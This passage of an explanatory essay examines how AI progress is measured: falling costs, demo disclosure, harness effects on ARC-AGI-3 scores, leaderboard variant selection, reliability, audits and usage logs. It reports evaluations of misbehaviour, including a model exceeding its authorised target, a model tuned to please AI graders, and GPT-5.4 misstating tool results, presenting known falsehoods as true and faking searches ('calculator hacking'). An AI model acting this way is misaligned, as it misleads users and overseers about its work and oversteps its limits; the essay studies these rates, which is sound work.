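The strongest practical argument for watching showcases is that they often predict the standard product. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year, which is faster than building costs have ever fallen. At that rate, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two.

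Roodman and Bye describe one measured lag in detail. In January 2025 a version of OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology for about 30 cents a question. Just under eighteen months later GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for about four hundredths of a cent, a 725-fold drop and much faster than average. One reason may be that costs fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and under 5-fold a year two years later. Companies can perhaps charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

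The speed of the fall also depends on the task, at 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. Other researchers' figures vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of about 24-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 3-fold on another. The direction is clear, but anybody who uses the 13-fold figure to plan a budget should allow for a wide margin.

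Another way to gauge the lag is by what people can run at home. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. On that evidence, a student with a good gaming computer could expect to run a model that matches today's leading test scores within about a year.

These figures concern test scores, but a product needs more than a good score. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article commented that open-ended work also involves retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and predicted that the full cost would fall much more slowly. This seems right for something like Cursor's browser, where a cheaper model would not reduce the time a person spends looking for security holes. Another reader, Nils H. Lehr, asked how much of the fall in price came from AI companies selling at a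 loss. If investors are covering part of the cost, prices could stop falling or even rise while the technology keeps improving.

A forecast based on cost also assumes that cost is the obstacle, so it works well for a demonstration that was expensive but reliable. Lower costs won't make a robot that fails in nearly half of attempts useful, unless somebody can check its work and let it try again. Dates are also hard to forecast. Apple had more information about Siri than anyone else and still got its own forecast badly wrong.

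### What a demonstration should disclose

Most of the confusion in these cases came from facts that the company knew and could have put in a caption. A useful caption would cover five things:

- **Attempts:** how many times the staff tried the task, how many attempts succeeded and how they chose the one on show.
- **Cost:** the money, time and computing that the result took, including the failed attempts.
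- **Help:** any hints, worked examples, editing or remote control, and how often a person stepped in.
- **Version:** the exact model, its settings and tools, and the software around it.
- **Availability:** whether customers can use the same thing now, at what price, and whether they get it by default.

For the cup trick, the caption might have read, "Still images and typed prompts, with two worked examples. Correct in 6 of 10 attempts." The numbers are invented because Google did not publish any, but a caption of that length would have prevented most of the argument about the video. A software demonstration should also include a working version and instructions for running it, as embedding-shapes asked of Cursor. With these, outsiders could have settled their days-long argument in an afternoon.

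Companies can fairly object that costs can be commercially sensitive, and that staff who have been experimenting with a new model for weeks may not know how many times they tried something. Staff can get round the second problem by choosing a task to show, freezing the prompt and settings, running it twenty more times and publishing how many runs succeed. The company would still have picked a task that suits its system, so the result wouldn't apply to other tasks, but viewers would know whether they had watched a normal attempt or a lucky one.

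## What controlled tests show: the best configuration and the product as sold

Running a fixed prompt twenty times would show viewers how often a system completes one task its maker picked. A benchmark applies the same idea to dozens or hundreds of tasks, often written by outsiders, so the maker has less room to choose flattering examples. But a benchmark score measures a model in one configuration, and customers may get another, so finding out how the product behaves requires testing it as sold.

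### How a benchmark run works

Suppose a company wants to know how well its model fixes software bugs. The test has six steps, and the company can make choices at each one.

1. It picks a benchmark and a set of tasks. Organisers often publish some tasks for practice and keep others private. A score on the public ones is weaker evidence, because developers can tune their software to them.
2. It connects the model to a harness, the software that supplies instructions, tools and memory. One harness might let the model run code, while another only lets it read and write text.
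3. It sets the effort level, which limits how much the model reasons before it acts.
4. It decides how many attempts each task gets, and whether to average them or keep the best.
5. It applies a scoring rule. A program may run tests on the repaired code, an expert may read it, or another model may act as judge.
6. It decides which results to publish and which rivals to put beside them.

El Filali and Bedar (2026) warn in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that a model trained on one conversation format may fail badly when a test gives it plain text. They also describe tasks that leave out a file path the grader expects, so the score partly measures whether the model guesses the path.

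The effort setting can determine which model ranks first. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index only at maximum effort. One level down, it ties with its main rivals at a score of 62.

The number of attempts is just as easy to overlook. One score that Willison picked out from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 99.2 per cent "within four attempts" on a test of taking programs apart. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded on only 70 per cent of single attempts would get the same score.

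Testers who want to know the most a model can do should choose the strongest option at every step, a practice researchers call elicitation. They should instead copy the product's settings if they want to know what customers will get. A score from one kind of test is often a poor guide to what the other would show.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. At each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The organisers, ARC Prize, first had about 500 members of the public play. The scoring compares the number of actions the model takes on each level with the median for the people who finished that level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that 100 per cent means finishing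 every level of every game at least as efficiently as that human baseline. A lower score can mean unfinished levels, wasted moves or both.

In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100 per cent. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that it did so on an adapted setup and scored 70.3 per cent on the standard one. The two setups differed mainly in what they let the model remember.

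OpenAI had already shown with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, how much this matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the cut-off with *compaction*, which summarises a long history so that the model can carry on. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

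OpenAI stood to benefit from this result, and it used the public games. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar comparison on private games, where the gap was also large.

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

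ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort levels. Its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. Effort level hardly mattered once the model could retain its reasoning. The adapted run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best standard run. The most expensive run used the standard harness with reasoning switched off, presumably because the model wasted so many moves.

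The choice of harness changes which model ranks first. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. But ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without mentioning the harness, lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and Fable 5.2 at 97.7. A buyer could choose either model depending on which list they saw.

OpenAI argues that the adapted setup is closer to real use, because ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex already keep reasoning and compact long conversations. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and because it thinks a truly general AI should be able to work with that. For someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT, OpenAI has the better argument. But a developer whose software discards the model's reasoning may get a result closer to the lower score.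 François Chollet, who devised the test, told The Decoder that different settings for different companies are acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". That seems right, and ARC Prize has said it will report both results.

Neither score is good evidence of typical behaviour, since few customers ask a chatbot to play an unfamiliar grid game. Ten days after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Mowshowitz found that feedback on it was mostly negative. Users said, in effect, that it could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. Mowshowitz collected reactions rather than surveying users, but a model could have this fault and still score perfectly on the games.

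A low score can mislead too. Zeng and colleagues wrote a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens and plan with it. Schema raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same public games from 13.3 to 95.35 per cent. The higher figure is somewhat generous, because they reran any game scoring below 80, using a higher effort level, and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified it either. But the reruns can't account for most of the rise, since Sol was already at maximum effort when it scored 13.3. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude in July that the model was unable to learn such games.

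### Private variants on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMArena, the company behind it, turns the votes into ratings. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a rating that put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. That rating was for an "experimental" version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download. The downloadable version came 32nd when the site rated it.

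*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the months before the release. Announcing the best of many variants raises the rating even if they are all equally good. If each variant's measured rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 would be rated about 20 points too high on average.

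Collecting more votes for the released model reduces the effect of this kind of luck, but not the effect of tuning for the voters. El Filali and Bedar note that voters may favour long or assertive answers over accurate ones, and a company with 27 variants can learn a lot about what voters like. Several of the paper's researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor of Meta, so they had a stake in the argument. But the drop from 2nd to 32nd place doesn't depend on their analysis.

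LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what it expected of developers. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, added the downloadable model to the leaderboard and updated its policies to make ratings fairer and more reproducible. It disputed much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, though, and defended testing before release as useful to developers. Developers do have good reason to try out several versions, but readers need the published rating to belong to a version they can use.

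### Succeeding eight times in a row

Benchmarks usually report an average success rate, but a lot of work requires an agent to succeed every time. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is

*p*^*k*

With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 8, the chance of eight successes is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent. A shop that gives such an agent eight refunds to process is more likely than not to see at least one mistake. To have a 90 per cent chance of processing all eight correctly, the agent would need a 98.7 per cent success rate on each refund. On the same assumption of independence, the model that scores 99.2 per cent within four attempts could have less than a 6 per cent chance of getting all eight right at the first try.

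The average doesn't show whether failures are random or always happen on the same tasks. One agent might succeed 90 per cent of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90 per cent. If a customer repeats one randomly chosen task eight times, the first agent has a 43 per cent chance of succeeding every time and the second has a 90 per cent chance. The second is also easier to work with, because users can learn which tasks it can't do and stop giving it those.

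*τ-bench* (2024), by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, tested whether an agent could complete the same task repeatedly. Simulated customers asked the agent to change or return orders, and a program checked whether the shop's database ended up in the right state. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 per cent on all eight of eight attempts. If every attempt at every task had an independent 61 per cent chance of success, it would have completed only about 2 per cent of the tasks all eight times. So GPT-4o handled some tasks fairly consistently, but succeeded at many others on some attempts and failed on others.

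GPT-4o is now very old. More recently, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 14 models on two benchmarks for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), measuring how consistent the agents were, how well they coped with small changes to a task, how predictable their failures were and how bad those failures were. Reliability had improved only a little, while average performance had risen a lot. Today's models are considerably better than those tested in early 2026, so the scores are probably out of date. But when a company announces a higher average score, its customers still can't tell from that whether the agent has become more consistent.

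### Passing the test and doing the job

El Filali and Bedar cite a useful criterion from Ofir Press, a creator of the coding benchmark SWE-bench, who asks whether a system that solved a benchmark would make anybody more productive. SWE-bench seemed to meet this standard because its tasks are faults that programmers had reported in real projects. Human reviewers checked 500 of these tasks to form SWE-bench Verified, and companies repeatedly quoted scores on it at launches.

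In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Memorised answers raise the score and bad tests lower it, so a score could look believable even when both faults had distorted it.

Even a perfect set of tests checks only what the code does when it runs, not whether the change duplicates existing code, ignores the project's conventions or is so tangled that nobody will want to maintain it. The coding company Cognition therefore designed FrontierCode 2.0, launched in October 2026, to grade each change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent, the best result in the comparison that Anthropic published with the model.

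That is probably closer to what a software team wants to know. It is also harder to measure, because maintainers disagree and running the code can't settle the matter. Cognition sells coding agents, so it has an interest in which qualities count. I still expect a team to learn more from a rough measure of whether it could use the work than from a precise measure of whether the tests passed.

Other fields have found that systems with equal scores can behave differently. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe a robot controller that only ever switches its motors fully on or fully off. It scored as well as ordinary controllers on standard simulated benchmarks, which measured only whether the robot did the task, but moving that way could damage a physical robot.

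El Filali and Bedar warn that when a model is used as the judge, the scores inherit that model's biases. Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it.

### Between the model and the customer

In all of these tests, the tester specifies which model receives the tasks. A customer's question passes through more steps and may not reach that model.

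Routing is one reason the product as sold can differ from the best configuration. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used an automatic switch to decide which questions needed the slower, stronger reasoning model. The switch broke for part of the first day, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that this had made GPT-5 seem much dumber. A benchmark run that day could have missed the fault, because testers would have selected the strong model by name.

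Safeguards can also change which model answers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers would rarely notice, but a security researcher might notice all the time. Suppose the strong model succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and the weak one on 60 per cent. If the safeguards divert 2 per cent of all requests, the average over all use is still 89.4 per cent. If they divert 60 per cent of the researcher's requests, her average is 72 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

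Testers sometimes leave the safeguards off on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the live product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The 48 per cent figure is a useful warning about what might happen if the safeguards failed, but it probably overstates how often customers would have seen this behaviour.

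Compression is harder to detect from outside. A model with 70 billion numbers takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per number and about 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version is much cheaper to run, but rounding the numbers changes some of the answers. The effect may be negligible for casual questions and noticeable in long calculations, so a provider that tests only casual questions could miss it.

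Price matters too, since OpenAI made GPT-6 Astra available to people on paid ChatGPT plans. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for a customer's hardest projects and Sol as the model for everyday work. Astra earned the perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, so the score is evidence about a model that OpenAI doesn't recommend for ordinary jobs.

Two customers on the same plan can get different answers, because many products now remember things about their users. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, measured this effect by having six models answer questions about the American midterm elections in 3,000 trials, always with the same search results. Adding a remembered preference for a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. Adding a memory that the user distrusted mainstream media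 raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points.

Hagar ran the models in an open-source harness because commercial products rarely let researchers see or control the memory. The experiment therefore establishes what effects memories can have, but not how often those effects occur in ChatGPT or Claude. It still exposes a weakness in any audit that uses fresh accounts, because those accounts have no memories and most regular users' accounts do.

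### An audit of news answers

The largest outside test of everyday chatbots on news is probably *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union published and the BBC led. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same set of news questions in 14 languages. They graded about 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they separated fact from opinion.

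Forty-five per cent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31 per cent of answers. Twenty per cent had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. Gemini did much worse than the others, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly with sourcing.

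An accurate answer could count towards the 45 per cent if it credited the wrong source, so the figure doesn't measure how often chatbots get the news wrong. The broadcasters chose the questions and asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Only records of real conversations could show which news questions people ask and how often. The graders worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for an audience, which could have made them strict, but that doesn't explain why they marked Gemini down so much more than its rivals.

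Still, the study tested the search, the instructions and the filters together, in the form that the public used, which no benchmark of a named model can do. In a smaller BBC study some months earlier, 51 per cent of answers had significant problems, compared with 37 per cent in the BBC's part of the later study. The two studies used different sets of questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Both are too old to describe the assistants of December 2026, but they are a good basis for another round.

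### Checking what a provider serves

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set by training, other companies can rent out access to the model. They all advertise the same model, but they may compress it or run it with different software. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way to check for such differences. The researchers collected many answers to the same prompts from each provider and from a reference copy running the published weights. They then used a statistical test to estimate whether each provider's answers could plausibly have come from the same model as the reference answers.

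In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the reference copy. The answers weren't necessarily worse, and the test doesn't show whether compression, a software fault or something else caused the difference. But a customer who chose one of those eleven services because of Llama's published scores would have been relying on a test of something slightly different from what the service provided.

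Outsiders can't do this with a model whose weights are secret, because they have no reference copy, so we depend partly on the developer's own account. Anthropic gave an unusually detailed one in September 2025, after weeks of complaints that Claude had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change to how the servers shared their work raised that to 16 per cent in the worst hour.

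About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, although the share of requests affected was small. The fault was also unevenly spread, because a user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Customers could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Claude had got worse.

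Anthropic wrote that its routine evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited how far engineers could look into conversations users had complained about. The company denied ever reducing quality because of high demand. Outsiders can't check that denial, but it is more credible than a simple reassurance because the rest of the account includes much that was embarrassing to admit.

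### Auditing a product that keeps changing

Companies can object that an audit of a live product is out of date by the time it is published. The European broadcasters, for example, reported in October 2025 on answers they had collected months earlier. This is a fair objection to treating one audit as a permanent verdict, but a poor reason not to audit, because people who used the product in June received the answers it was giving then. Frequent changes to the product make it more important to repeat the audit.

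Repeated tests need careful design. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 in March and again in June whether certain numbers were prime. In the first version of their paper, its accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. But every number was prime, so a model that mostly guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June would have shown the same fall without losing any ability. When they tested a mix of prime and composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84 to 51 per cent. The product had changed enough to cause trouble for a developer whose software relied on the old answers, but the first test gave a badly misleading picture of that change.

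Hagar's method includes several precautions that would also suit audits of live products. The software runs each question repeatedly and mixes up the order of the runs, so that if the provider changes the model partway through, the change won't affect only one of the conditions being compared. It also logs the model's inputs and outputs. An auditor of a live chatbot can't log the hidden instructions, but can record the date, country, plan, settings and full answer.

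The number of questions also matters. Suppose a chatbot's success rate falls from 90 to 80 per cent between two rounds. With 100 answers in each round, the difference has a standard error of 5 points, so the drop is only just convincing. With 400 answers in each round, the standard error is 2.5 points, and the same drop is hard to dismiss as chance. Asking the same 100 questions four times helps less than asking 400 different ones if the chatbot tends to fail on the same questions each time.

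Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating such audits as continuous monitoring, in which the auditor sets a limit in advance and keeps checking whether the system has exceeded it. The limit might be serious errors in 5 per cent of answers. A system at that limit would make about 20 serious errors in a sample of 400, and 32 would be strong evidence of a problem. But if each weekly check has a 5 per cent chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93 per cent. Weekly audits therefore need a stricter threshold for raising an alarm than a single audit does, or a rule that a second sample must confirm the first.

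Grading can also change over time, especially if a company updates the model that acts as judge. An auditor can check for this by keeping a published model unchanged on their own computer and including its answers in every round. If that model's marks rise or fall by more than chance would explain, the grading has changed, and the auditor shouldn't attribute that change to the product. Some questions should stay secret so that nobody can train on them, and some should be new each time, because old news questions no longer test knowledge of recent events.

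## What records of everyday AI use show

An auditor who asks a chatbot 400 questions has to choose which questions to ask. The European broadcasters asked about news and a coding benchmark covers software faults, but only records of real use can show how often people ask a chatbot about either. AI companies keep these records in *logs*, which store conversations with details such as the date, the country and the customer's plan. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several studies of their logs since 2025, and OpenAI has also used old conversations to test new models.

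### From a conversation to a percentage

OpenAI publishes regular figures on ChatGPT under the name Signals. In the guide to the first version of the data, OpenAI describes how it turns private messages into public percentages:

1. The company samples 100,000 messages a month from adults with consumer accounts.
2. Software strips out personal details.
3. A language model reads each message, with the earlier messages for context, and classifies it by written instructions. To explain what counts as work, the instructions offer "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example and "does ice reduce pimples?" as a counterexample. No researcher reads the messages.
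4. Each message gets a weight, so that every day counts in proportion to its real traffic.
5. The company adds a small random amount to each count before it publishes the shares. This technique, called differential privacy, makes it hard to learn anything about a particular message from the published figures.

To study quality, researchers also have to grade the chatbot's answers, and they usually use another language model to do it.

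Sampling error is small in a study of this size. If 5 per cent of 100,000 messages are about one topic, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. But if only 500 of those messages come from a small American state, the standard error for that state is about one percentage point. OpenAI warns that its state figures are more variable.

Wrong labels can cause larger errors. Suppose 30 per cent of messages are really about work, and the classifier recognises nine in ten of those but also labels a tenth of the others as work. It will label 34 per cent of all messages as work, and a larger sample won't correct the error. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post, objects that OpenAI's researchers validated their classifiers on only 149 conversations, and that the human annotators often disagreed. Even if the annotators had always agreed, a sample of 149 could measure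 a classifier's accuracy of 90 per cent only to within about five percentage points.

### The usage-weighted rate

Once a company knows how common each kind of use is and how often it goes wrong, it can calculate the usage-weighted rate:

R = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢ is the share of use that falls on kind *i*, and *r*ᵢ is the failure rate for that kind. The formula multiplies each share by its failure rate and adds the results. In this invented example, the last column assumes that a failure on a medical question counts ten times as much as any other failure.

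| Kind of use | Share of use | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 conversations | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing | 70% | 4% | 280 | 280 |
| Looking up facts | 25% | 2% | 50 | 50 |
| Medical questions | 5% | 30% | 150 | 1,500 |
| All uses | 100% | 4.8% | 480 | 1,830 |

The usage-weighted failure rate is 4.8 per cent. Medical questions account for about 31 per cent of the failures but 82 per cent of the loss. A company would probably start with writing if it wanted to reduce the number of failures, and with medicine if it wanted to reduce harm. The loss figure assumes that a medical failure is ten times as bad as other failures. Somebody has to make that judgement, because the logs don't record it, and it affects the result more than any other number in the table.

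The medical failure rate is also the hardest to measure. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include only about 50 medical ones, which gives a standard error of about 6.5 points. The company would do better to grade several hundred extra medical conversations but keep the medical share of the average at 5 per cent.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is averaged over conversations or people. Suppose ten heavy users have 90 conversations each and fail in 2 per cent of them, while a hundred light users have one conversation each and fail in 20 per cent. The failure rate is 3.8 per cent of conversations, but the average person's failure rate is about 18 per cent. A company could truthfully advertise 3.8 per cent while most of its customers had an experience closer to 18 per cent. Yet a heavy user has about an 84 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure over 90 conversations,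 compared with 20 per cent for a light user.

PPC Land reports that in Anthropic's sample from February 2026, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users. The difference remained after Anthropic controlled for the task, the model and the country, so experience does seem to matter. If experienced users also have more conversations, an average over conversations will overstate how well Claude works for beginners.

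In a survey linked to its logs, Anthropic (2026) sampled at most 20 sessions per person, which stops a few very heavy users from dominating the results. Managers made up 23 per cent of the roughly 9,700 respondents, but management tasks made up only 4 per cent of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than managing. Studying tasks would therefore be a poor way to learn who the users are.

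### What people use ChatGPT and Claude for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, follows the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, when about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted it. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study, gives the sample as 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations. The largest topics were practical guidance (28.3 per cent), writing (28.1 per cent) and seeking information (21.3 per cent). According to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, users asked for information or advice in 49 per cent of messages, asked ChatGPT to produce something in 40 per cent, and did neither in 11 per cent.

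Programming made up only 4.2 per cent of messages, and relationships and personal reflection 1.9 per cent. A *Harvard Business Review* article that had named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI relied on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora. People probably post more often about turning to a chatbot for comfort than about using one to shorten an email.

These shares change when the product changes. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that multimedia rose to 7.8 per cent of messages after the company released a new image generator in April 2026, though it was still behind the three largest topics.

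Claude's users look quite different. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up 34 per cent of conversations on Claude's consumer site in November 2025. The share was 46 per cent for traffic through its API, the connection that businesses mostly use to build Claude into their own software. The two companies use different categories, so we can't compare 34 per cent directly with ChatGPT's 4.2 per cent, but the categories are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Part of the explanation may be that programmers choose Claude. OpenAI's figures also exclude business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so they probably underrepresent business and technical use, according to the company's *Signals individual data* (2026).

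The date of the sample matters too. Anthropic's earlier reports each used about a week of conversations, and the March report (Anthropic, 2026) covered 5 to 12 February. By June the company was sampling every day, and it found that personal use rose from around 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays to just under 50 per cent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. If a chatbot were bad at tax, a sample from one week in February would make it look safer than it was in April.

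### How well benchmarks match these uses

Some of the tests that companies quote at launches fit these records well. Correcting errors in software was the most common single task on Claude's consumer site, at 6 per cent of conversations, and made up about a tenth of API traffic. A benchmark of software repairs is therefore a reasonable test for Claude's customers, but it covers little of what people do with ChatGPT.

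Advice and explanation are much more common, but a program can't easily mark them. In Anthropic's June report, the most common results of a conversation were an explanation (17 per cent), a document or report (15 per cent) and guidance (11 per cent). There is no automated test for whether someone got good advice about a difficult landlord, so benchmark writers have a reason to prefer mathematics and code.

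Most of these conversations also did not use the kind of model that leads the benchmarks. Opus, one of Anthropic's most capable models, handled 54 per cent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 per cent of sessions in ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product for longer tasks.

### Users choose the tasks

METR, a group that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Its benchmark gave about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic made a similar estimate from its logs, with Claude itself judging which conversations had succeeded, and got 3.5 hours for the API and about 19 hours for the consumer site.

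Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference. People break a long job into steps and correct Claude along the way, which is a real advantage of the product that a fixed test may miss. They also bring tasks they expect Claude to succeed at, which raises the success rate without making Claude more useful.

This selection can even make an improving system look worse. Suppose people have 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones, and a chatbot succeeds on 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 20 per cent of the hard ones. People have learned to give it all the easy tasks but only ten of the hard ones, so its success rate in the logs is 80 per cent. A new version is better at both kinds of task, succeeding on 95 per cent of the easy ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones. People are impressed enough to give it all hundred tasks, and the success rate in the logs falls to 73 per cent.

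The company can detect this by weighting easy and hard tasks the same way for both versions. On the old mix of 60 easy and ten hard tasks, the new version would succeed 87 per cent of the time. Publishing the success rates for both the old and new mixes would show that the chatbot had improved and that people were now giving it harder tasks. But people may still be holding back their hardest problems within each category, and reweighting cannot correct for those missing requests.

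The logs also lose people who give up on the product altogether, just as the later surveys at Grünau missed residents who had left.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A company would like to know a model's failure rate before releasing it, but has no logs of that model yet. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has tried to predict this rate from conversations with the previous model.

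The researchers take a real conversation, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Suppose someone explains a dispute with a landlord over six messages and then asks for a letter. The new model gets all of these messages, with their typing errors and missing facts, which a test writer might not think to include. Another model grades the letter. After release, the same grader grades a sample of the new model's real conversations, so the researchers can compare the predicted rate of bad behaviour with the actual one.

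They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, Codex, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models. The main test covered 20 kinds of bad behaviour by GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their predictions before they looked at the results, although they had revised the method after the model came out. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

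| Behaviour | Previous model | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicated was false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
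| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first prediction would have been very useful as a warning that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools about three times as often as the previous model. The last, that *calculator hacking* would become much rarer, was badly wrong. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. This became more common, and the predicted rate was 21 times too low.

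The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. The replay method was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most needs to know about these categories, but it can't identify them in advance. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates across three releases, but an assumption of no change would probably correlate well too, because some behaviours are always far more common than others.

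Replaying ordinary conversations predicted the direction of a change better than OpenAI's older tests, which use real prompts that had caused trouble before. In the 13 cases where disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying gave the right direction in 12 and the older tests in 7. A collection of past failures is good for checking whether old problems have gone away, but it is probably less useful for detecting new ones.

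To find out why some predictions failed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer real conversations from its own users. Any remaining error then had to come from differences between the test software and the live product. Those differences explained most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI's problem was nearly the opposite of the one in the office that Menezes and colleagues studied, where the error came from assumptions about users.

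Tools are harder to imitate when a model uses them to edit files or send messages, because an unreleased model could do real damage with access to live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it a copy of the code from the time, records of earlier tool responses and other aids. A judge model then picked the simulated session as the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The simulations evidently convinced a model, but predictions based on them may still be inaccurate.

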